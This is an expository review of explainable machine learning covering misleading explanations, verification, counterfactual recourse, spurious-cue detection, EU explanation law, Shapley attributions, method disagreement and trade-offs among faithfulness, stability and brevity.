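Someone who wants trust for its own sake can design an explanation to produce it. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed this in *How do I fool you?* with a model that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. They first asked 47 law students which features such a model should and shouldn't use. The students rejected race and gender above all, and most wanted it to consider past jail terms and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features most students wanted.

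They also built three stand-in models from if-then rules to explain the original model. All three matched the original model's outputs in at least 97% of cases. Each of 41 students saw either the original model or one of the explanations and said whether they would trust the original model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The real model | 9.1% |
| Rules that used both the rejected and the wanted features | 10% |
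| Rules that used neither | 70% |
| Rules that used only the wanted features | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 9% and 88% is too large to be due to chance.

A stand-in that doesn't use race can match the outputs of a model that does, because other features carry much of the same information. In the extreme case, where two features always have the same value, a stand-in that uses one will reproduce every output of a model that uses the other.

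The students' trust also fails Jacovi and Miller's test. The rules that led 88% of them to trust the model would equally well describe a model that ignored race, so replacing the biased model with an unbiased one would not have changed what they saw. Letting people question the model may help. Of six other students who could ask how it treated defendants of different races, only one trusted it.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

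Fok and Weld explain these disappointing results by arguing that an explanation helps someone make a decision to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a way through. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the answer or solve the maze herself. If the AI draws the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall. She then has to solve only the mazes where the path is wrong, so she can benefit from the AI's help even if it is less accurate than she is.

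Highlighted words can work in the same way. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can check the answer in seconds. But if an AI highlights praise for the special effects in a film review and concludes that the review is positive, the reader has to read the rest to check, because the review may end by calling the film terrible.

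Fok and Weld collected 29 experimental results. In 21, explanations did not allow verification, and the person and AI together did no better than the more accurate of the two. In three more, including two from Bansal and colleagues, they did better together, but the AI's answer and confidence were enough without an explanation. In the other five, a maze study by Vasconcelos and colleagues and four studies of question answering, explanations seemed to help, and people could check the answers. However, the results were already known when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

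Verification is also a matter of degree. Fok and Weld class the meal experiment among those without verification. Yet one set of similar plates showed that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and people caught more errors when shown similar plates than when shown ingredients. This partial check seems to have reduced over-reliance, at least compared with showing the ingredients.

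An explanation's faithfulness matters less when people can check the answer, as when a doctor compares a model's evidence with the patient's records. Even a perfectly faithful list of feature weights may leave the doctor unable to tell whether the answer is right.

For many important decisions, no explanation can let people check the model's answer. For example, whether a defendant will reoffend depends partly on things that haven't happened yet. An explanation can still reveal a serious fault, such as when a lung cancer model highlights a mark outside the lung. But the model's answer could be right even if its reason is bad, so the doctor still has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

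More recent work hasn't settled how well explanations reduce over-reliance in such cases. Cau (2025) describes the evidence on feature-based explanations as inconclusive. The effect may also depend on a person's *need for cognition*, which is how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of individual outputs reduced over-reliance among people with a low need for cognition and increased it among people with a high one. This is the opposite of what one might expect, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone designs a system around it.

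### Designs that favour appropriate reliance

If users have to decide whether to accept each output, the best explanation is usually evidence they can check faster than they could do the task themselves. An AI that answers questions about a contract should point to the clause that supports its answer. But the evidence has to match the question. If the AI is asked which of three exits from a maze is nearest, showing the path to one exit doesn't show that the others are farther away, so Fok and Weld suggest showing the shortest path to each.

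Where users can't check the answer, a good statement of uncertainty may be more useful than an account of the model's reasoning. It has to be *calibrated*, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Bansal and colleagues found that their review model's raw confidence scores were badly calibrated and corrected them before the experiment. But everyone who got the AI's advice also saw its confidence, so the experiment doesn't show how much the confidence contributed.

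Warnings about known failures help users decide which outputs to check. Photographers override automatic exposure in snow because they know it fails there. If a screening model almost never raises a false alarm but often misses cases, its users can accept the alarms and carefully check everything it clears. In the apartment-price experiments, a message about the odd combination of rooms undid the harm from displaying the model's weights. Developers can only warn about failures they have found, so useful warnings depend on first testing the model on varied cases.

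Another popular idea is to make people think by having them decide before they see the AI's answer. Earlier studies found that this reduced over-reliance or improved decisions. In Spillner and colleagues' 2026 experiment, however, it increased over-reliance, and explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance. Explanations raised reported trust when people decided first, but slightly lowered it when people saw the AI's answer immediately. Spillner and colleagues recommend testing a system in the workflow that people will use.

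*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) lists better-calibrated trust among the practical benefits that interpretability research should try to demonstrate. A hospital could test for this by giving doctors past cases with known outcomes, including many that the model got wrong, and measuring how often they accept its right and wrong outputs with and without an explanation. If both rates rise together, the explanation has made the model more persuasive without helping doctors tell when it is wrong.

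## Explanations for recourse, repair and legal challenge

A doctor who gets a model's diagnosis needs an explanation to decide whether to accept it, but other people need one because they want to change something. A rejected loan applicant wants the bank to approve her next time, a developer wants to fix a faulty model, and someone who thinks a decision was unlawful wants to overturn it. Orgad and colleagues would judge interpretability research in general by whether it leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made. The content an explanation needs depends on the decision it is meant to inform.

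### Recourse: what the applicant could change

*Recourse* means getting a better decision from a model by changing something about one's own situation. The usual tool is a counterfactual explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, considered such explanations for three aims: understanding a decision, contesting it and altering future ones. Formally, the method looks for an altered application *x′* that solves

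minimise cost(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = approval

where *x* is the original application and *f* is the model. The result depends heavily on how one defines the cost.

Suppose a bank's model calculates

score = income in thousands of dollars − 10 × late payments − ½ × percentage of credit limit in use

and approves anyone who scores 0 or more. An applicant earns $40,000, has two late payments on record and owes $3,000 on a card with a $5,000 limit, so she is using 60% of it. Her score is 40 − 20 − 30 = −10, and the bank rejects her. Any change worth ten points would have led to approval.

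A simple way to measure how hard each change would be is to divide it by how much that feature typically varies among applicants. For example, income might typically vary by $20,000, late payments by one and credit use by 25 percentage points.

| Change that brings the score to 0 | Cost by this measure | What she would have to do | Better able to repay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 more income | 0.5 | Find a better-paid job | Yes |
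| Credit use of 40%, by repaying $1,000 | 0.8 | Find $1,000 | Probably, a little |
| Credit use of 40%, by raising the limit to $7,500 | 0.8 | Call the card company | No |
| One fewer late payment | 1.0 | Wait for the record to expire | No |

The formula selects the extra income, which is probably the hardest change for her to make. Ranking the changes by effort would select the phone call. If the aim is recourse, the ranking should reflect what the applicant can do, and the search should exclude changes she can't make. "One fewer late payment" is a good description of why the bank rejected her, but she can't go back and pay on time.

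The phone call is Lipton's example of a change that improves a credit score but not the ability to repay. The model can't distinguish the call from the $1,000 repayment, because both appear in its input as 40% credit use. If many applicants make the call, the bank will lend to people who are no safer than before, and credit use will become a worse predictor of who repays.

To find changes that really help, the search needs a second condition:

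probability of repaying, if she makes the change ≥ the bank's target

The bank can't tell from the model's weights whether a change meets this condition. The weights reflect which past applicants repaid, and people who use little of their credit may have repaid because they were careful with money, not because their credit use was low. An applicant who lowers her credit use may not become more careful. The bank would need evidence about what causes people to repay, such as a trial in which it helps some applicants pay down their debts.

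The advice also has to remain true long enough for her to act on it. If the bank retrains the model or raises the threshold while she is saving the $1,000, she can follow the advice and still be rejected. A bank that offers recourse should therefore say how long it will honour the advice.

A counterfactual explanation can be true and useful while revealing very little about the model. Suppose a second model works in the same way but also subtracts 30 points from anyone who lives in a certain district. Our applicant lives elsewhere, so all four changes would work equally well with either model, and her explanation wouldn't reveal the penalty. A woman inside the district with the same finances would score −40. The bank could truthfully tell her that another $40,000 of income would have led to approval, without mentioning where she lives. The two women would notice something odd only if they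 compared their explanations.

A statement given for recourse has to be accurate about one change, which anyone with access to the model can check by running it with that change. The applicant doesn't need a complete account of the model, and a bank that wants to keep its model secret would prefer not to give one. An auditor looking for discrimination would need much more than a statement about one change.

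### Repair: finding a fault nobody suspects

A developer who wants to repair a model often doesn't know at first what is wrong. One common fault is relying on a *false cue*, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection to it. In 2019, for example, Badgeley and colleagues found that a model trained to detect hip fractures relied on which scanner had taken the X-ray.

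In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal such a fault to someone who doesn't already suspect it. They planted false cues in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. Each cue was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and appeared only in images of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

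To confirm that a model had learned the cue, they took images that it had put in other classes, added the cue, and calculated

spurious score = images that move to the cue's class / all images tested

Models above 0.85 counted as relying on the cue, and models below 0.1 for every cue counted as sound.

The researchers tested four kinds of saliency map, a method that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction, and TCAV, which measures how much a concept chosen by the user affects the output. When the hand X-ray contained the tag, they compared each saliency map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The similarity was 0.65 to 0.81 for models that relied on the tag (1 means identical), but it was still 0.46 to 0.61 for sound models. A developer who sees the tag highlighted therefore can't conclude that the model uses it. TCAV gave fewer false alarms, but it could detect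 the tag or the stripes only if the user thought to test for them. Neither the maps nor TCAV reliably revealed reliance on the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps of faulty and sound models on images without the tag, to imitate a developer who doesn't know about it. They concluded that the maps would not help such a developer detect the fault. Their results are less clear than this suggests, because for three of the four methods the similarity between the maps on hand X-rays was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by their own guideline. However, a developer with a single model would have no sound model to compare it with.

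In a more direct experiment, they asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had been warned about possible false cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| What people saw | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
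|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Saliency maps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the faulty model. Each explanation did lower the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, but the training images lowered the sound model's rating by just as much. Only people given both a warning and TCAV rated the faulty model below the middle of the scale.

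A later paper, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), proposed a different measure for unknown cues. The measure allows comparisons between all types of explanation, and the paper concluded that some explanations may be effective after all. But explanations of faulty and sound models can differ measurably without a person noticing anything wrong in either.

Explanations have also, in real cases, revealed cues that nobody was looking for. LIME showed that the forum classifier relied on the word "Posting", for example. That word was in 22% of the training messages, so a developer who looked at ten random messages would have a 92% chance of seeing it at least once, and would easily recognise it as irrelevant to religion. If a cue is in only 1% of images, a developer who looks at 50 has about a 39% chance of seeing it, and may not recognise it even then. Explanations are more likely to help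 with common, visible cues than with rare or subtle ones.

A developer who suspects a particular cue, such as a tag in the image, may not need an explanation. She can paste the tag onto other images and count how many predictions change, which is how Adebayo and colleagues identified their faulty models. This test works less well for a cue such as scanner type, which is hard to add to an existing image.

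A company choosing a debugging tool could run a similar test on its own staff. It would plant several faults in copies of its model, give the copies and some sound models to developers who don't know what to look for, and count both the faults they find and the false alarms they raise. After a repair, the company could measure the spurious score again to see whether the model still relies on the cue.

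### What European law requires

The GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, limits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22 allows them in certain cases, such as when they are necessary for a contract or the person consents. The person can then ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), she can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

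The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was wrong.

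The Court held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let the person understand which of her data the system used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, and a company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The explanation is mainly meant to let her contest the decision. For a credit score, the Austrian court could find it enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

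Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides case by case how much the person can see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

The European Commission has since proposed changes to Article 22. A draft compromise between member states appeared to drop the changes to the article's structure, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

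The EU's AI Act adds two duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. When an organisation bases a decision on such a system's output, Article 86 lets the person affected demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, but it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. Article 13 requires the supplier to make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The supplier must also provide instructions that cover the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that could affect that accuracy.

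In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 13 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI covered by EU product-safety law. It also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not Article 86, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It is therefore unclear how much anyone can use Article 86 before December 2027. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly. Read literally, this exemption could keep a bank's existing credit model outside Article 86 for years.

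| Duty | Desiderata | What the law leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Faithfulness ("actually applied"), intelligibility to the person, usefulness for contesting | How faithful, by what test, and which of many possible counterfactuals to give |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Faithfulness about the system's role, intelligibility to the person | What counts as a main element of the decision |
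| AI Act, Article 13 | Warranted trust and appropriate reliance by the organisation | How transparent is enough, and whether the system must explain individual outputs |

A person who can't see the model can judge an explanation by little except its plausibility, which is not one of these requirements. Dun & Bradstreet's "equal weighting" was easy to understand and sounded reasonable.

In its position paper *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks for guidelines that would fill some of these gaps. It wants explanations under Article 86 to help people recognise breaches of the law, including biased training data and a lack of human oversight. It also wants companies to provide explanations without being asked, and to give reasons for any refusal. An account of why a model rejected one applicant would not contain most of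 what BEUC wants. Someone would also have to report how the supplier collected the data and what the bank's staff did with the output.

### When the explainer is the opponent

The law generally relies on the company that made a decision to explain it, and that company may prefer that nobody challenges the decision. Bordt and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable here. They imagine a company that wants an accurate model and explanations that nobody can contest. The model has only a coarse, incomplete description of each person, which limits what an explanation can refer to. Even within that description, no explanation is uniquely correct, so the company can choose one that suits it.

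Lakkaraju and Bastani had to build their misleading explanations deliberately. Bordt and colleagues argue that a company has enough freedom in choosing explanations that it doesn't need to design anything to exploit a particular explanation method. In the loan example, the bank has several true explanations to choose from. The applicant would have little to argue with if the bank cited her income, but if it cited her credit use, she might ask why a phone call to the card company would have made her creditworthy.

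A regulator could remove most of this freedom by fixing the method in advance, including how to measure the difficulty of a change and which features an explanation has to consider. The bank would then have to report whatever change the method produced, so it could not choose a convenient explanation for each applicant. But it could still design its model with the required method in mind.

Some explanations are useful whatever the company's motives. If the bank cites two late payments and the applicant has never paid late, her own bank statements will prove the mistake, and she doesn't have to trust the bank's account of its model. This check only works if the explanation includes the incorrect data, so she should also ask for a copy of all the data the bank used, which the GDPR entitles her to.

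Letting someone else examine the model is probably the strongest protection. The Court already requires companies to submit information they claim is a trade secret to a regulator or court. With access to the second loan model, an expert could submit pairs of applications that differed only in the district and would find the 30-point penalty immediately. This largely concedes the argument, because the evidence would come from testing the model and not from the bank's explanation. The expert would also need to look for indirect effects, because changing only the district would not reveal whether the model used a feature correlated with it, such as the branch where someone applied.

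## Where the goals conflict

A bank that wants to avoid a dispute can choose whichever true explanation suits it. People with no such motive also have to choose, because two explanations of the same output can both be correct but give different numbers if they answer different questions. This can happen even in a model with two features.

### Two correct attributions for one output

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. Imagine that the members join one at a time, and each gets credit for the rise in earnings when she joins. Her credit depends on who is already there, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

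credit for member i = average over all orders of [v(earlier members and i) − v(earlier members)]

where v(S) is what the group S would earn by itself. To explain a model's output for one person, researchers treat the features as the members and define v(S) as the output they would expect if they knew only the features in S. The credits then add up to the difference between this person's output and the average output. SHAP, a widely used family of attribution methods, calculates or approximates these values.

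A model can't run with features missing, so someone has to decide how to fill them in. For example, a model might output x₁ and ignore its other feature, x₂. Both features follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. If both equal 1 for a particular person, the model outputs 1.

One option is to fill in the unknown feature, x₁, independently of the known one, x₂. The expected value of x₁ then stays at 0 even when x₂ is 1. The other option is to infer x₁ from x₂. People whose x₂ is 1 have an average x₁ of 0.8, so the expected output is 0.8.

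| Known features | Expected output, unknown feature set independently | Expected output, unknown feature inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

There are two possible orders. If x₁ joins first, it gets credit of 1 and x₂ gets nothing, whichever option the researcher chose. If x₂ joins first, it gets 0 under independence, leaving 1 for x₁, but it gets 0.8 under inference, leaving 0.2 for x₁. Averaging the two orders gives

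- set independently: x₁ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, x₂ = (0 + 0)/2 = 0
- inferred: x₁ = (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6, x₂ = (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4

Under inference, a feature that the model never uses gets 40% of the credit.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) calls the first version interventional and the second observational, and argues that neither is right in general. The attributions of 1 and 0 describe what the model does with its inputs, while those of 0.6 and 0.4 also reflect the statistical dependence between the two features in the data.

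They tested both versions on two tasks. In the first, they trained a linear model on real loans and set each applicant's features to the average one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they used the interventional ranking. This follows almost directly from the arithmetic, because a feature's interventional attribution in a linear model is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the output changes when the feature moves to the average.

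The second task was to find genes that affect how a cancer responds to a drug. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes but simulated the drug response from 40 of them, so they knew the right answer. Their model tended to use only one gene from each correlated group, and the observational ranking recovered more of the 40 than the interventional ranking did. Because the model was only a means of learning about the genes, the researchers could also improve the interventional ranking by training a different kind of linear model, one that spreads its weights over correlated genes.

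Each version has a known weakness. The interventional one can run the model on combinations of features that rarely occur, such as a very high x₁ with a very low x₂. The observational one can credit features the model doesn't use. In health data on 25,535 people, Chen and colleagues found that it credited body mass index for the predictions of a model trained without it. They suggest using this to detect a model that relies on substitutes for a sensitive feature such as race. But the attribution by itself wouldn't show an auditor whether the model used race itself or something correlated with it.

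Neither version necessarily shows an applicant what would happen if she actually changed x₂. The answer depends on why the features are correlated. If something else causes both, changing x₂ would not affect x₁, and the attributions to x₁ and x₂ would be 1 and 0. If x₂ causes x₁, raising x₂ to 1 would raise x₁ to 0.8 on average, and the attributions would be 0.6 and 0.4. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) requires the user to state such assumptions and builds them into the calculation. The choice is still open in practice, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes it as a source of controversy.

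### Questions that an attribution can't answer

Applicants are likely to read a positive attribution for income as meaning that more income would raise their score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques et al., 2022) proves that this inference can fail badly for methods with two common properties. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on some baseline data. It is *linear* if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's slope along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual one.

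Two hypothetical models score loan applicants by income alone, and both give a score of 0 to someone with no income. Model A's score rises by 1 for every $40,000. Model B's score rises to 2 at $30,000, then falls by 1 for every further $10,000. An applicant who earns $40,000 scores 1 with either model. If the baseline is no income, completeness requires the attribution for income to be 1 − 0 = 1 in both cases. Yet a small raise would increase her score with model A and reduce it with model B, so the attribution doesn't show which way her score would move.

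The theorem generalises this example. Suppose a user wants to detect some behaviour of the model within a given range around a person's value of a feature, such as whether the output rises with income. The user looks only at the attribution. Then, over all the models that the user considers possible,

lowest detection rate ≤ highest false-alarm rate

A coin toss does equally well, since its two rates are the same. The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the person's value, and some of the baseline data must fall outside the range in question. Second, the set of possible models must include models that behave in each of the two ways the user wants to distinguish inside the range, while following various simple bent lines outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models don't.

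This result covers the worst case, so attributions could still work well on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average performance, and proved that for a family of simple polynomials with one feature, the attribution has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used attributions to judge whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. For almost every combination of dataset and task, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. LIME and the model's plain gradient sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

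A question may be simple to answer once the user states it precisely. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether one pixel of a watermark affects a model that reads X-rays. She can change the pixel at random, run the model again and see whether the output changes. Assume the output can't change faster than the pixel does, she tries changes of up to 5%, and she cares about output changes of more than 1%. By the formula in the paper, each try has at least a 40% chance of revealing such an effect, so five tries have at least a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵). A pixel with no effect will never cause a false alarm.

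The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of features. For ten pixels at once, the chance per try falls to 0.4¹⁰, about one in 10,000, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that finding more than 90% of effects takes roughly 20,000 runs. That is practical for many models, but the auditor needs access to the model and some limit on how abruptly its output can change.

### Different neighbourhoods, different answers

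*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) showed that eight popular attribution methods follow the same basic procedure. Each changes the input and fits a linear model to the original model's behaviour on the changed inputs. The methods differ in which changed inputs they use, called the *neighbourhood*, and in what the linear model has to match. The table shows five of the methods.

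| Method | How it changes the input | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Removes random features, giving more weight to copies close to the original | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Removes random features, with weights that produce Shapley values | Outputs |
| Plain gradient | Adds a vanishingly small amount of noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Adds a larger amount of noise | Slopes |
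| Integrated Gradients | Scales the whole input between zero and its actual value | Slopes |

Suppose a model outputs x², and a person's x is 1. The plain gradient is the slope at that point, which is 2. Integrated Gradients averages the slope between 0 and 1, which gives 1. If x rises to 1.1, the output rises by 0.21, which is close to the 0.2 predicted by the plain gradient and about twice the 0.1 predicted by Integrated Gradients. If x falls to 0, the output falls by 1, as Integrated Gradients predicts, while the plain gradient predicts a fall of 2.

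Han and colleagues turned this into a "no free lunch" theorem. Let *d* be the smallest worst-case error any linear model can achieve over all inputs. However well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least *d*. For x² on inputs from 0 to 2, *d* is 0.5, and the tangent at x = 1 is off by 1 at both ends. If the original model is itself linear, *d* is zero and the theorem sets no limit on how well the explanation can fit.

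The choice of neighbourhood also affects which method does best on a test of faithfulness. Han and colleagues explained a neural network that predicts countries' life expectancy, then changed the features that each method had ranked as unimportant, which should make little difference to the prediction if the method is good. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients did best. When they added noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. The deletion scores described earlier therefore favour methods that learn from deletions. That is reasonable for a user who wants to know what happens when a feature is missing, but not for one who wants to know the effect of a slightly higher income.

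### What practitioners do when methods disagree

Few users specify a neighbourhood, but many run several methods and compare the results. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who regularly used attribution methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. They compared which features came top, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the output. They didn't compare the raw numbers, which they knew were on different scales.

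The amount of disagreement varied widely. For a model that sorts news stories by topic, Krishna and colleagues compared the 11 top-ranked words from each pair of methods. For most pairs, fewer than 10% of the words had the same rank in both lists. On photographs divided into segments, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked the segments very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which ranked individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

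In a separate survey, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for the same prediction about a criminal defendant. In 68% of responses, they judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. They gave three main reasons for preferring one explanation: its method was better in general, for example because its theory was sounder or its paper more recent (33%); the explanation matched their intuition (32%); or LIME and SHAP were the right tools for tabular data (23%). None of these reasons concerns the purpose of the explanation. Choosing by intuition means choosing the most plausible explanation, which could have led the pneumonia team to discard the asthma rule.

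Fourteen of the participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Of these, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and two proposed using a measure such as fidelity. The sample is small, but it suggests that many people who use these tools have no principled way to choose between the tools.

Two explanations can give the same feature opposite signs and both be correct. For model B above, Integrated Gradients gives income a positive attribution because the applicant scores higher than someone with no income. The plain gradient is negative because a raise would lower her score. Only the gradient is relevant if she wants to know the effect of a raise. One of the data scientists had seen one explanation in which a bankruptcy counted towards refusing a loan and another in which it counted against refusal, and took this as a clear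 contradiction, but both explanations might have been correct.

Developers can also reduce disagreement by changing the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to the training objective, with an adjustable weight. This could help if the trained model behaves more simply around each input, but agreement alone doesn't show that any of the methods answers the user's question.

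### Short, stable or faithful

Even with a single method and question, users want several things from an explanation at once. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) reviewed mathematical measures of explanations in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* and found that nearly all fall into four groups: faithfulness, complexity, *robustness* (whether similar inputs get similar explanations, called stability here) and *homogeneity* (whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people). A loan applicant needs a short list with no false entries, because she may act on any of them. A scientist looking for interactions between proteins might accept a long list with some false leads, because missing a discovery would be worse.

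The bank's model from the previous section, which computes a score from income, late payments and credit use, shows how brevity can reduce fidelity. If the three features are independent and have standard deviations of $20,000, one late payment and 25 percentage points, then with the model's weights they contribute 400, 100 and 156 to the score's total variance of 656.

| Features in the explanation | Share of the variation in scores that it reproduces |
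|---|---|
| Income | 61% |
| Income and credit use | 85% |
| Income, credit use and late payments | 100% |

An explanation with two features that averages 85% can still leave out something important for one person. This one omits late payments, which lowered the score of the applicant in that section by 20 points.

Correlated features make short explanations look better than they are. In the Shapley example, a stand-in model using only x₂ would reproduce 64% (0.8²) of the variation in the output, even though the original model ignores x₂.

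A shorter explanation can also be less useful. In Hong and Roth's experiments, a single influential word helped a reader predict a language model's behavior far less than a whole sentence did.

Stability conflicts with faithfulness when the model itself changes quickly from one input to the next. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, let users set the balance directly. Their method finds the attributions that minimise a weighted sum of penalties, one for each property. For the model x² and two people with x = 1 and x = 2, the slopes are 2 and 4. A simple version of the method would choose attributions *a* and *b* to minimise

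(a − 2)² + (b − 4)² + λ(a − b)²

The first two terms penalise unfaithfulness, and the last penalises any difference between the two people's explanations. The weight λ sets how much stability matters.

| λ | Attribution at x = 1 | Attribution at x = 2 | Difference between them | Error in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| ½ | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Very large | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

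No choice of *a* and *b* makes both the difference and the errors zero. Tadesse and colleagues note that faithfulness, stability, low complexity and *smoothness* (similar attributions for similar features) can all be optimal at once only if the model is linear. Even for a linear model, an exact explanation can't be short if the model uses 50 features, because it has to list all of them.

The best balance depends on the task. In earlier experiments that Tadesse and colleagues cite, people were better at checking whether a model complied with rules when they had faithful explanations, and better at predicting its behavior in new cases when they had stable ones. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) offers a method for running such experiments. The method generates explanations that are sparse, stable or both, and otherwise as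 faithful as possible, so that researchers can test which properties a task needs.

### Which conflicts could better methods remove?

Some of the conflict between stability and faithfulness comes from the method rather than the model. SmoothGrad, which averages the slope over noisy copies of the input, is meant to trade some faithfulness for stability. Tadesse and colleagues found that it sometimes reduced faithfulness without improving stability. For a model that outputs x³, the slope is 3x², and averaging over noise with standard deviation σ gives 3x² + 3σ². Every attribution is now wrong by 3σ², but the difference between any two people's attributions doesn't change. For a model that outputs eˣ, noise with a standard deviation of 1 multiplies every slope by about 1.65, so the attributions are less faithful and also differ more from one person to the next. A method that optimises both properties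 directly avoids losing faithfulness without gaining stability.

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) also suggests that both properties can improve together when an explanation is much more sensitive to small changes than the model is. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust explanations should help uncover faithful ones. This is plausible when the method itself causes the instability, for example by using too few random samples. It can't hold in general, because an explanation that never changes is perfectly stable whether or not it is faithful.

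Better methods can't remove a conflict that follows from the requirements themselves. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that, for some models, no attribution can both always point towards a better decision and change smoothly with the input. Its example is a website that rejects profile photographs with too little contrast between the person and the background. Let x be the person's brightness minus the background's, and let the contrast be x². Suppose a user can change x by up to 2 and needs to raise the contrast by 1.

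If x is above 0.75, only brightening the person relative to the background will work, so the attribution must be positive. If x is below −0.75, only darkening will work, so the attribution must be negative. If the attribution changes smoothly between these values, it must pass through zero at some point where either change would work, but it indicates neither. If it jumps from positive to negative instead, two almost identical photographs get opposite recommendations.

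The proof assumes that the explanation gives only one direction, so Fokkema and colleagues suggest avoiding the conflict by listing both options in the middle range. The conflict also disappears if the acceptable inputs form a region without dents or holes, because a small change in the user's input then causes only a small change in the nearest acceptable input. The bank's model meets this condition because it approves everyone on one side of a straight boundary. Where the conflict does arise, Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse first, since that is the purpose of the explanation.

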